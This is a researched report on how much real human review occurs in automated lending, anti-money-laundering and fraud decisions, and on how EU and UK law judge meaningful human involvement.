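The score and the cut-offs come next. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this part of the path for German loans of up to about €1 million, partly from interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. The software combines the bank's own data, such as the applicant's account history, with a score from a credit bureau, usually Schufa. Staff then see the result as a traffic light. Green means they should generally approve the loan, red means they should refuse it, and yellow means the software has no clear answer. Applications with a yellow light go to a risk analyst, who does the job of the underwriter in the invented example.

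The analyst can consider additional criteria and decide largely independently of the software. The adviser at the front desk has much less freedom. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by HIIG, the Berlin institute behind the study, says advisers can see the score but have no authority to decide when the data are clear. American mortgage lending has a similar division. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes loan officers who collect an applicant's documents and underwriters in a separate department who make the final decision. A customer may therefore be wrong to assume that the bank employee she met decided her case.

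Advisers can still affect the result by noticing when the software misrepresents an applicant's finances. A banker told Züger and colleagues about a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension was due to start. The money easily covered the gap, but the software would have treated him as having no income. In another case, a bank gave a mortgage to parents on parental leave after an employee suggested processing the application manually. Online forms often have no field for explaining such circumstances. Züger and colleagues suggest that when no adviser is involved, the applicant takes on a human-in-the-loop role, since so much depends on how well she fills in the form.

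Finally, the lender sends an offer or a refusal. A refused applicant may be able to ask for a review. If the software refused her automatically, the employee who handles her request may be the first person to read the file.

### Why lenders refer the middle scores

Suppose a lender earns £400 on a loan that the customer repays and loses £3,600 on one that defaults. It breaks even when the chance of default is 10%, because 0.90 × £400 equals 0.10 × £3,600.

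An applicant with a 9% chance of default is close to that line. If the lender approved her without a review, it would earn £40 on average. Suppose her payslips would show that her true risk is either 4% or 14%, with equal probability. An underwriter who reads them will approve the loan in the first case, for an expected profit of £240, and refuse it in the second, avoiding an expected loss of £160. The average profit rises to £120. If the review costs £15 in staff time, the lender is £65 better off than if it had approved her without a review.

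For an applicant at 2%, the payslips might move the estimate to 1% or 3%. The lender would approve the loan either way, so it would have wasted £15. It would also waste the £15 on an applicant at 30% if the payslips could move her estimate only to 25% or 35%, because its decision would not change.

A referral band therefore makes commercial sense, because it sends human reviewers the cases that new information is most likely to change. But this reasoning depends on every score being roughly right, so it does not hold for an applicant whose credit file contains another person's debts.

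Suppose this lender receives 10,000 applications a month. The identity and affordability checks refuse 500. Of the rest, the software approves 5,500 with estimates below 5% and refuses 3,000 with estimates above 15%. That leaves 1,000 for the underwriters, who approve 600 and refuse 400. People therefore decide 10% of the applications and make 400 of the 3,900 refusals.

At half an hour each, the referrals take 500 hours a month, which is enough work for about four underwriters. If two of the four leave, the lender can narrow the band until the remaining two can handle the referrals. About 500 applicants a month would then get an automatic answer instead of a person's, for reasons unrelated to their finances. Züger and colleagues list a shortage of skilled staff among the factors that influence German lending decisions.

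In *AI in Financial Institutions*, a 2026 survey of 110 executives by the consultancy BRG, 45% said their firms used AI to sort, route and pre-approve credit applications, and 38% said their firms used it for underwriting and pricing.

### Overrides in both directions

An underwriter overrides the system when she departs from its recommendation. A yellow light comes with no recommendation, so whatever an analyst decides in such a case is not an override.

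Many lenders express the score in points, with more points for lower risk. A low-side override approves an applicant whose score is below the cut-off, and a high-side override refuses one whose score is above it. The man with the severance pay needed a low-side override. An adviser described a high-side override, in which colleagues turned down a sound business customer because the bank had once had a default in the same industry. A researcher told Züger and colleagues of a lender that will refuse even a consumer loan that looks good on paper if the employee has a bad gut feeling.

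*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines a design much like the yellow light, in which the software warns a lender that its prediction is uncertain. The most troubling scenario is when the model's prediction favours approval and the lender refuses anyway. If lenders do this more often to members of a protected group, that group would have fared better without human review.

American mortgage data show how often lenders depart from software recommendations, but not always why. Bhutta and colleagues studied nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019 that lenders had run through one of three government-backed underwriting systems. Lenders do not have to follow these systems' recommendations. For example, an underwriter can approve an applicant who has a good explanation for a blemish on their credit record, even if the software would reject them, or refuse an applicant who cannot prove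 their income, even if the software would accept them. Lenders refused a larger share of applicants than the software did in every racial and ethnic group.

Some of those extra refusals come from lenders' rules rather than human judgement. Many lenders apply "overlays", their own stricter standards on top of the government programme's. If the programme's software accepts a credit score of 620 and the lender requires 640, an underwriter who refuses an applicant at 630 departs from the software's recommendation only to follow the lender's rule.

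An analysis on the World Bank's finance blog found that an applicant's chance of rejection depended partly on which loan officer handled the case, even after allowing for differences between borrowers, loans, places and lenders. Loan officers don't make the final decision, so they may affect it through the help they give with paperwork.

Business lending gives people more room to disagree with the system, but much of their disagreement is predictable. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) compared a scorecard's risk ratings for commercial loans with the final ratings managers assigned. The managers often changed the ratings substantially, yet fairly simple algorithms could reproduce their choices with more than 95% accuracy. The managers were partly making up for a scorecard that did not distinguish well enough between industries, and a better scorecard could have made many of these corrections.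 Some other adjustments reflected how well the borrower's business was run, which a person may have to judge before any algorithm can use it.

### Why lenders limit overrides

Lenders commonly require underwriters to record a reason for each override. They may require a senior colleague's approval or limit the total number of overrides. They also track whether loans approved by override default more often than other loans.

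Lenders have good reasons for these limits. The cut-off reflects the results of thousands of past loans, whereas an underwriter may be relying on a handful of cases she remembers. Frequent overrides also make it harder to tell whether the score or the staff are responsible for the lender's losses. Discretion also leaves room for discrimination. After allowing for the software's recommendation and the risk factors in their data, Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders were about two percentage points more likely to refuse Black applicants than White ones. They attribute at least part of this gap to risk factors missing from the data, but a lender that doesn't monitor its overrides could not offer that defence with much confidence.

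The same limits reduce what a human in the loop can do. Suppose an underwriter reviews 240 applications a month that fall below the cut-off, and the lender allows her to approve 5% of them, or 12. If she finds a thirteenth applicant who deserves a loan, she must refuse him, persuade a manager to make an exception, or wait until next month. The lender could still accurately say that she can overturn the system's decisions, without mentioning the monthly limit.

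Monitoring also affects the two kinds of override differently. If an underwriter approves someone below the cut-off who later defaults, the loss is recorded against her, but nobody will know if she refuses someone above it who would have repaid. An underwriter who worries about her record therefore has a reason to be strict. Züger and colleagues write that staff may be more cautious when a bonus depends on accurate forecasts than when it depends on the amount they lend. They add that employees who fear serious consequences for a mistake may be less willing to depart from the system at all.

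### How many applications get an automatic answer

Published figures are scarce, and some are old. *2018 Trends In Automated Decisioning For Consumer Lending* surveyed American credit unions, which are customer-owned lenders. Motor Finance Online reported on a month of applications to 13 British vehicle-finance providers. For small businesses, Experian's *Application auto-decisioning* (2012) gives a credit bureau's rough view, not survey results.

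| Product | Source | Date of figures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loans at US credit unions | *2018 Trends In Automated Decisioning For Consumer Lending* | 2018 | 30.3% decided automatically, 69.7% reviewed manually |
| Personal, car and home-equity loans in the US | Upstart | May 2026 | More than 90% of loans made were fully automated |
| UK motor finance | Motor Finance Online | Undated | One-third of applications refused automatically, 49.5% accepted |
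| US mortgages | Bhutta and colleagues | 2018–19 | Nearly 90% of the applications sampled went through automated underwriting, but an underwriter decided |
| Small-business loans that require financial statements | Experian | 2012 | Probably none decided automatically |

None of these figures is for credit cards alone, and only the credit-union survey comes close to giving a referral rate. Its "reviewed manually" figure could include lenders that had no scoring software to refer applications to a person. The survey also appears to average the credit unions' own percentages, which would give a tiny credit union as much weight as a large one.

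The difference between 30% and more than 90% does not measure how much lending changed between 2018 and 2026. Upstart built its business on automation, while many credit unions avoided it because of its cost or because they considered it impersonal. Upstart's figure also leaves out refused applicants, and the phrase "no human intervention by Upstart" does not rule out a check by the bank funding the loan.

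The motor-finance figures are old and come from a small sample, but they are still useful for estimating underwriters' workload. Just over half of the 80,450 applications did not succeed, and software refused about two-thirds of those. The lenders employed 272 underwriters. If they read every application that the software did not refuse, each would have had about 200 a month, or nine or ten per working day. That is enough time for a real review, so the underwriters' contribution was limited mainly by which applications reached them.

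For mortgages, the 90% measures how widely lenders use the software, not the share of mortgages decided by machine. In business lending, people also tend to handle the larger loans. Experian says this is because these loans are valuable enough to cover the cost of a manual review. A £3,000 personal loan may not be valuable enough to justify one.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found the same pattern in workshops with 13 banks in 2025. Its summary, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), reports that AI generally supported a person's decision, except for small retail loans, where banks often automated the decision. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, caution against generalising from these banks to the whole sector.

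### Calling the process human-led

Nine of the banks in the workshops answered a question about human involvement in credit scoring. One had no human in the loop, and one reviewed the AI's decisions manually. Four used AI to support decisions but not to make them, and three chose "other". The ECB adds that banks interpreted "human in the loop" differently, and that for some it meant only explaining a decision to a customer who asked.

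An employee can explain a credit decision to an applicant without reviewing it. The employee might tell her that her debts were too high relative to her income without checking whether the debts are hers, and may have no power to change the decision if they are not.

A lender can also call its process human-led because people wrote the rules. In the German banks, managers set the rules for which applicants get a green, yellow or red light, and IT staff build those rules into the software. Züger and colleagues would count people in such roles as humans in the loop if they have a significant effect on the quality of decisions. Counting them this way is useful for studying where responsibility lies, but in the terms used here the managers are over the loop, since they have never seen the applicant's file.

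A lender can also point to its appeals process, but how much appeals add depends on how many people use them, and the ECB gives no figure for that. Suppose 2% of the 3,500 applicants whom the invented lender refuses automatically each month ask for a review. Employees would read 70 more files, and if they reversed a third of those refusals, about 23 people would get a loan. Employees would not read the other 3,430 refusals, even though the lender could truthfully say that each of those applicants had been free to ask for a person.

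Applicants may also not know what to challenge. Banking experts told Züger and colleagues that consumers understand too little about the criteria behind credit decisions. The woman with another person's debts in her file has strong grounds to challenge a refusal, but she will probably do so only if the refusal letter leads her to check her credit record.

### When software prepares the file

Even an underwriter who reads every application may be working from a case that software has already put together. The German banks' recommendations depend heavily on a score calculated by a credit bureau, and the EU's highest court has held that relying strongly on such a score can make the result an automated decision in law. The underwriter can see that the score is low but may not be able to see which entry lowered it or whether that entry is correct.

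Some reviewers don't know what kind of system they use. Employees at the German banks called their software AI, but managers explained that it followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. HIIG warns that staff who misunderstand the system may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

The way software presents a number can also steer the person who decides. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) gives a theoretical example of a loan manager who is too cautious about high probabilities. When the software shows an 80% chance that an applicant will repay, he acts as if it were 67%. Software that has learned this habit can show him 94% instead, so that he acts as if the chance were 80%. Although the manager still makes every decision, the software adjusts the number to steer him towards a particular one. This might improve his lending, but it would also leave him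 unable to correct the software when he was right to be cautious.

Language models extend this influence from a single number to the whole file. For larger loans, an underwriter usually works with a credit memo, which sets out the applicant's finances, the main risks and a recommendation. If a language model drafts the memo, it selects the facts and orders the risks. The underwriter can edit the draft, but if it omits a warning from the company's auditors, she will find out only by opening the original accounts. None of the banks in the ECB's workshops reported using generative AI for credit scoring. They cited cost, development time and doubts about its trustworthiness. A bank that doesn't use generative AI for scoring could still use a language model to draft credit memos.

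*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype that assembles such a file. One model estimates the applicant's risk of default, and other components add the factors behind the estimate, relevant passages from the lending policy and statistics about past loans. AI agents coordinate the work, and a person makes the final decision. In tests of the policy search, the best method put the right section first for 26 of 28 questions. For the other two, a reviewer who read only the first result would have relied on the wrong part of the policy.

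The prototype labels an applicant a "predicted default" if the estimated risk is 23% or more. Tiwari tested it on 56,311 loans made in 2018. His published accuracy figures imply that the model gave this label to about 39% of the borrowers, and that roughly three-quarters of those it labeled repaid. None of his seven research questions covers how reviewers respond to the file. Reviewers who saw only the words "predicted default" could easily take them as the answer, but they might look more closely if they knew how often the label was wrong.

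## Where does a person enter anti-money-laundering and fraud decisions?

In lending, a person usually sees the applications that the software cannot settle. In anti-money-laundering work, a person sees the customers the software has flagged, and a bank normally reports a customer to the authorities only after an employee agrees. But in card fraud, the software first blocks the payment or lets it through, and staff deal with the result afterwards.

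### From alert to report

Suppose the owner of a car wash deposits $9,400 in cash on six days within two weeks. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so repeated deposits just below that amount may be an attempt to avoid a report. The bank's monitoring system might raise an alert by applying a rule that looks for repeated cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000, or by comparing the car wash with similar businesses.

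A first-level analyst then quickly reviews the alert, a step known as triage. If the bank's records show that the car wash has always taken this much cash, she may close the alert. Otherwise she passes it to an investigator, who studies more of the account's history, searches news reports and other outside records, and recommends whether to tell the authorities. A designated employee or a committee makes the final decision. If they decide to report, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces America's main anti-money-laundering law, the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). Large banks may have a department for each step, while in a small bank one employee may do several, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for American bank examiners.

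The legal test for reporting a transaction leaves a lot to judgement. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), against Bank of America, sets out the test. A bank must report transactions that total $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that they involve criminal money or an attempt to evade the rules. It must also report a transaction that seems to have no lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, if it has examined the available facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. It does not have to establish that anyone committed a crime. The FFIEC manual calls the decision "inherently subjective". It says examiners should not criticise a bank that followed its procedures and decided not to report, unless the failure to report is significant or the bank acted in bad faith.

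Banks generally have 30 days to file a report, counted from when a review gives them reason to consider the activity suspicious, not from the software's alert. The review has no fixed deadline; the manual requires only that it take a reasonable time. The owner of the car wash could have moved his money weeks before the bank files. A person takes part in the decision to report him, but the bank accepted his six deposits as they arrived, without anyone reviewing them.

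### What "people review every alert" leaves out

Banks have traditionally had staff review almost every alert, because reporting to the authorities requires judgement and the monitoring system flags few enough transactions for staff to handle. Staff review almost none of the transactions that the system doesn't flag, because there are far too many.

Suppose a bank monitors 1,000,000 accounts, and criminals are using 500 of them to launder money. In one month the system raises alerts on 6,000 accounts, including 300 of the 500. Analysts review every alert, so the bank can accurately report a human review rate of 100%. But the other 200 laundering accounts are among the 994,000 that nobody reviewed. Even if the analysts never made a mistake, the bank would find only 60% of the laundering accounts.

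The bank could raise its thresholds so that the system produced 3,000 alerts, 220 of them on laundering accounts. Analysts would still review 100% of alerts, they would have twice as long for each, and a smaller share of the alerts would be false. The bank's oversight would look the same or better on every measure based on alerts, but the bank would miss 280 laundering accounts instead of 200.

Managers choose these thresholds, and they can choose badly. The FFIEC manual gives the example of a filter that reacts only to more than $10,000 of cash in a day, which would miss the car wash. New York's financial regulator, NYDFS, found a real case at Block, the company behind the payment app Cash App. According to the regulator's *Consent Order* (2025), one of Block's checks on Bitcoin payments raised no alert for an analyst to review until the receiving wallet had more than 1% exposure to wallets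 connected with terrorism, and it did not block payments automatically until the exposure passed 10%. The regulator objected that Block had no risk analysis to justify any threshold above zero.

A bank can learn of a suspicious customer without an alert, for example when a cashier notices something odd or the police ask about an account. The FFIEC manual treats these as normal sources of cases and acknowledges that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. A bank can also find some of what its system misses by investigating a sample of accounts that fell just below the alert threshold.

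### How many alerts are false?

People who sell or write about monitoring software often claim that more than nine in ten alerts are false. Software vendors make versions of the claim in Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, CallSphere's *AI Agents for Financial Compliance and AML Monitoring* and Corsa's *What Is Agentic AI for AML Compliance?* (2026), as does a PYMNTS news article, *Revolut’s AI Outperforms Human Reviewers at Detecting Financial Crime*.

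| Where the figure appears | Share of alerts said to be false | Origin given with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction Scanner | More than 90% at most banks | McKinsey |
| Sanction Scanner | 85–90% | Everest Group, 2025 |
| PYMNTS | Up to 95% | Retail Banker International |
| Corsa | 90–95% | None |
| CallSphere | More than 95% | None |

None of these figures comes from a supervisor or from data that a reader could check, and the vendors benefit from high ones because their products promise to reduce false alerts. The figures also change as people repeat them. Sanction Scanner calculates that a bank with 1,000 alerts a day could spend 450 to 712.5 hours a day reviewing legitimate activity, at 30 to 45 minutes per alert. This assumes that 90% to 95% of alerts are false, although the most recent benchmark it quotes is 85% to 90%.

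The claim is still plausible. At the bank with a million accounts, 5,700 of the 6,000 alerts (95%) concern honest customers. The system flags fewer than 0.6% of honest accounts, but there are so many honest accounts that they still make up most of the alerts. Statisticians would call the 0.6% the false-positive rate, but the compliance industry usually means the 95%, so a reader should check which of the two a reported "false-positive rate" is.

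A bank also rarely learns whether an alert was false, and tends to count one as false when an analyst closes it without a report. If tired analysts close more alerts to get through the queue, the bank's false-positive figure rises, which makes the alerts appear not worth reading. Published false-positive percentages are therefore best treated as rough industry estimates of the share of alerts that banks close without a report, not as measurements of how many customers were innocent.

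### Software that closes alerts

Banks have tried to reduce this workload by scoring alerts. Chartis' *The third era of alert adjudication* describes systems that give each alert a risk score, based on factors such as the size and frequency of the payments. The systems automatically disregard alerts that score below a set level, so analysts see only the rest. Oracle's *Anti–Money Laundering AI Explained* likewise describes AI tools that close low-risk investigations or move them down the queue.

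Suppose the bank with 6,000 alerts buys such a tool, and it closes 4,000 of them, 3,970 concerning honest customers and 30 concerning launderers. More than 99% of its closures are correct, and it has cut the number of false alerts that reach analysts by 70%. It has also discarded a tenth of the laundering that the monitoring system had found. Both results are consistent with a vendor's promise of 70% fewer false positives. If the bank now uses the word "alert" only for the 2,000 cases that reach an analyst, it can still say that people review every alert.

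AI agents go further because they can investigate an alert before closing it. The vendor Taktile advertises agents that close low-risk alerts by themselves and document their reasons, while analysts get the high-risk ones. RegTech Analyst's *How AI agents are cutting costs in AML operations* describes an agent named Evan that reads news stories about customers and handles a set of search results in two or three minutes, when an analyst would need 10 to 20 minutes for each result. The article calls this "human-in-the-loop" because the agent sends the riskiest cases to a person. In this report's terms, those cases are referrals, and no person is in the loop for the others.

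The financial-technology company Revolut divides the work in a similar way. Cetin Duransoy, a Revolut executive, told PYMNTS that its AI monitoring now performs "statistically significantly better than human reviews of the transactions", and the company's investigators deal only with higher-risk cases. He may be right, since a person who has already reviewed many dull alerts that week is not hard to outperform. But the comparison depends on an accurate record of which transactions were criminal, and that record is least reliable for cases that neither the software nor the staff considered suspicious.

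KPMG's *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance* says that regulators will not accept AI as the "final actor on a case disposition", so human oversight is mandatory. It also reports that AI agents are eliminating 80% to 90% of false alerts in sanctions screening, which checks customers and payments against lists of sanctioned people and organisations. If no analyst confirms those closures, the agent is the final actor for most alerts. The two statements are then consistent only if an alert becomes a "case" when a person receives it.

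It is hard to say how common automatic closure is. In BRG's survey, 44% of executives said their firms used AI for financial-crime screening and transaction monitoring, and another 47% said they planned to, but these figures do not separate AI that raises alerts from AI that closes them. A rule FinCEN proposed in 2026 may soon give American banks another reason to adopt AI. According to BRG, officials deciding whether to take action against a bank could consider whether it used AI to provide useful information to law enforcement.

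### When an agent writes the case

Agents also prepare the cases that people do review. KPMG reports that AI already fills in 50% to 70% of the narratives in suspicious activity reports, where the bank explains what happened and why it seems suspicious. This could mean 50% to 70% of the reports or of the text in each one. Tools that summarise cases have cut an investigator's preparation time from 45 minutes to seconds.

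Much of that preparation was copying and pasting, and an investigator who no longer does it could spend longer on the decision. But she also learned about the customer while gathering the facts. If she had read through the car wash's account herself, she might have noticed that its largest supplier had opened an account at the same branch in the same week. If the agent's summary leaves out the supplier, she has no particular reason to check the account.

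The danger is greater when an agent drafts the reasons for closing a case than when it drafts a report, because police officers can read a poor report and ask the bank for the supporting documents. If an investigator accepts the agent's persuasive explanation of why six cash deposits are normal for a car wash, the bank closes the case without filing a report.

### Banks that had reviewers and still failed

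Recent American enforcement cases show that suspicious activity can reach the people employed to review alerts too late, or not at all. The failures occurred at different points in the process.

At TD Bank, people entered at the very beginning, when they decided what the automated system would monitor. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* (October 2024) describes how the bank deliberately excluded all domestic automated clearing house transfers (a common type of American bank transfer) and most cheques. This left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, so analysts could receive alerts from only the remaining 8%. The bank also added no new monitoring scenarios from 2014 to 2022, despite introducing new products. Three money-laundering networks exploited the bank's failures, one of them with help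 from five employees. FinCEN found, as quoted on NYU's compliance blog, that the bank failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion.

American Express National Bank concentrated its risk assessment on its relatively narrow range of deposit accounts and paid too little attention to its main products, credit and charge cards. According to *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026), the bank failed over a decade to properly identify, evaluate and report roughly $13 billion of suspected money laundering through trade. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined the bank.

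One of Bank of America's failures was that an alert might never reach an investigator. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) found that the bank lacked appropriate thresholds for deciding which alerts should lead to a case and put too few resources into investigations. In October 2026 the OCC imposed its largest penalty ever on the bank, $750 million. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports that the bank had known for years that it was not passing potentially suspicious activity to investigators, and that it was still failing to do so more than a year after the 2024 order.

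Treasury investigators concluded that Bank of America relied heavily on police enquiries and warnings from other financial institutions, instead of its own systems, to find some of its suspicious customers, according to Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*. The bank reported more than $5 billion of suspicious transactions late. FinCEN's $1.2 billion penalty includes the OCC's $750 million. Bank of America admitted the facts in FinCEN's order and told CNBC that it was "far along" in fixing the problems.

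Block's alerts did reach a review queue, but the queue grew faster than staff could work through it. The backlog rose from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020. NYDFS attributes this partly to Cash App's growth and partly to new monitoring tools that produced more alerts. Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days from the alert to recommend whether to file a report. From February 2021 to September 2022, an investigation began 70 days after the alert on average, and the report followed after 129 days. Some reports took over a year. Even if Block had eventually reviewed every alert, suspicious customers could still have used the app for months. Block paid a $40 million penalty.

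These findings concern coverage and delay more than alerts closed too hastily. They come closest to assessing the quality of individual reviews when they criticize staff. The OCC considered that some American Express employees lacked enough expertise, and that key people at Bank of America lacked proper training in identifying and investigating suspicious activity. Its 2024 order also required Bank of America to write standards for closing different types of alert and to record the key facts behind each decision not to file a report, without which nobody could later check whether the decision was sound.

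### Why a fraud check cannot wait for a person

When a customer taps her card in a shop, the terminal sends a request through the card network to her bank and usually gets an answer in a second or two. In that time the bank has to check her balance, the status of her card and the risk of fraud, so the fraud model has only a fraction of a second to produce its score. Instant bank transfers allow slightly longer, but in the European Union the money must arrive within ten seconds, which is too little time for an analyst to review the payment.

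The bank sets score thresholds in advance, as a lender does, but the software usually has to handle the middle scores too, for example by asking the customer for extra proof of identity. Brazilian banks can hold a suspicious transfer for an analyst to review. That delay is tolerable when a customer is paying a builder, but not when she is waiting at a till.

### What staff do afterwards

Imagine that a woman on holiday tries to pay £640 for a hotel room. The model gives the payment a high fraud score because she has never used her card in that country, and the terminal declines it. Her bank texts her to ask whether the payment was hers. She replies "yes", tries again, and the payment goes through. No bank employee took part, so the customer was the only human in the loop.

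If she misses the text, she has to phone. An adviser asks her security questions, reviews the blocked payment and removes the block. The adviser has the power to change the outcome, but gets involved only after the software has acted and the customer has called, when the hotel may already have given her room to someone else.

If the software instead approves a thief's payment, the bank learns about it when the customer sees it on her statement and reports it. Staff then cancel the card, decide whether to refund her and try to recover the money. They can restore her balance, but a thief who received an instant transfer may have withdrawn the cash within minutes.

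Fraud teams also work through queues of payments that the model flagged as risky but allowed. An analyst might call the customer, freeze the account to prevent further losses, or mark the payment as genuine so that it can be used to train the model. Like the adviser on the telephone, the analyst is repairing or limiting the effects of a decision the software has already made.

This arrangement depends on having enough people to correct the errors. During the pandemic, Bank of America's fraud filters wrongly froze the accounts of customers who received unemployment benefits through the bank. According to Visbanking's *CFPB and OCC Fine BoA $225 Million*, a 2022 settlement required the bank to give those customers the money they had been denied, compensate them for the harm caused by the freeze, and offer a formal review to any who wanted more. A review that comes after the rent is due cannot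 undo all the harm to someone without savings.

In its *Consent Order* (2025), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, found that Block had failed to provide effective customer service for Cash App, and that this was unfair under consumer law. When software makes the first decision about a payment, customer service may be the only human oversight that the customer can reach.

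### How often do banks block the wrong payment?

Banks rarely publish the share of payments their analysts review or the share of blocked payments that were legitimate. In the simulation of Brazil's payment system by Zeimarani and colleagues, analysts reviewed roughly 15 other payments for each real theft. This ratio is close to the one vendors quote for money laundering, but it comes from a model of a bank rather than a bank's records.

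A bank could estimate the number of wrongful blocks from its customers' replies. The invented bank with a hundred million payments a year blocks 80,000 of them without an analyst checking. Suppose 30,000 customers confirm that the payment was theirs, 20,000 say it was not, and 30,000 never answer. Some who didn't answer were victims of fraud, and others paid with a different card. Between 37.5% and 75% of the blocks were wrong, depending on how many of those who didn't answer had made the payment.

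The bank would report that 60% of blocks were wrong if it counted only the customers who answered, but 1% if it counted only formal complaints and 800 people had made one. A low rate of complaints about blocked payments is therefore very weak evidence that the fraud model is accurate.

For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer asked 230 American banking professionals which type of detection system had the highest risk of model drift (a loss of accuracy as conditions change), false positives or governance problems. Fraud models came first with 37%, compared with 22% for money-laundering monitoring. Because the question combines three problems, the answers do not show that fraud models block more innocent people. Wolters Kluwer attributes the result to fraudsters constantly changing their methods, which can make a model much less accurate within months.

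### Who finds out about a mistake

In anti-money-laundering work, staff decide which of the system's alerts to pursue, while in payment fraud they correct actions the system has already taken. A survey might therefore record a person in the loop for money laundering but not for fraud, even though staff see very little of the traffic in either (0.6% of accounts and 0.1% of payments at the two invented banks).

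Fraud and anti-money-laundering checks also differ in who notices mistakes. The woman at the hotel knows immediately that her bank has made a mistake, and she has every reason to tell it. A fraud team hears about many of its errors within hours or days. The owner of the car wash may never learn that an analyst considered him suspicious, because American law forbids a bank from telling a customer that it has reported him. He therefore has no chance to explain if his cash came from a legitimate busy fortnight, and if he is a launderer whose alert the analyst closed, he has no reason to point out the error.

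Closing alerts automatically makes anti-money-laundering work more like fraud work, because software acts first and people can only check some of its decisions later. But nobody calls the bank about a wrongly closed alert, so the bank will learn of the mistake only if it reopens some of those alerts itself or if the police inquire.

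## What does the law count as real human involvement?

In the European Union and Britain, a refusal by software alone has different legal consequences from one in which a person took a real part. A refusal still counts as automatic if an employee confirms the software's answer without assessing it. Courts and regulators have judged whether a review is real mainly by what the reviewer could do, what she did, and whether the company can prove it.

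### Article 22 and what a human step changes

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introductory notes give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

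A lender may still refuse applicants automatically if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. If the lender relies on contract or consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also explain the logic involved. *ECJ on scoring* (2025), by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes a case in which a mobile phone company refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment. When he asked how the assessment worked, the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria cited business secrets. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must put the claim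 to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer.

If an underwriter really decides the application, Article 22 does not apply. The lender then does not have to rely on one of the three exceptions or meet the extra duties that come with them, so it has a reason to report a human step.

European privacy authorities anticipated that companies might add a person just for show. Their 2017 guidelines, which Rijo quotes, require human involvement to be more than "a token review". If an underwriter confirmed two hundred refusals an hour without opening a file, Article 22 would still apply to those refusals.

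### When the score is already the decision

A German woman, known in court papers as OQ, could not get a loan after the credit bureau Schufa gave a lender negative information about her. Schufa disclosed her score and outlined its method, but would not say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that the word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay, that Schufa produces this probability automatically, and that the score affects the applicant significantly. On the last point, it relied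 on the referring German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

The court also wanted to close a gap in the rules on automated decisions. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain its score under those rules, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human step. If a bank employee signs every refusal but nearly always follows the bureau's score, her signature does not stop the score from being an automated decision. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023) extended the point to AI systems that prepare proposals for people to sign off, and warned that the automated result must not play the decisive role.

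How strongly a lender relies on a score is a question of fact, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, pointed out a week after the ruling. If one bank approves 5 of 1,000 applications with scores below the usual minimum and another approves 150 of 1,000, the score looks much more decisive at the first bank. But the judgment sets no percentage, and underwriters who examine every file may still agree with a good score nearly every time. A low override rate is a warning sign, and the bank would need records of its underwriters' work to show that they do more than follow the score.

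The ruling has had practical effects. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man whose Schufa score had kept him from renting a home or getting insurance.

### The British test

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026. The lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply to earlier decisions. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

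The act also changed the consequences of that classification. A British lender may now automate significant decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions, unless it uses especially sensitive data, such as health information. It must tell applicants about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A lender therefore has less reason than before to deny that software makes its decisions, though claiming meaningful human involvement still lets it avoid these safeguards.

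The fullest account of the test is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data-protection law. (ADM stands for automated decision-making.) Under the draft, a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where she can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
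- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

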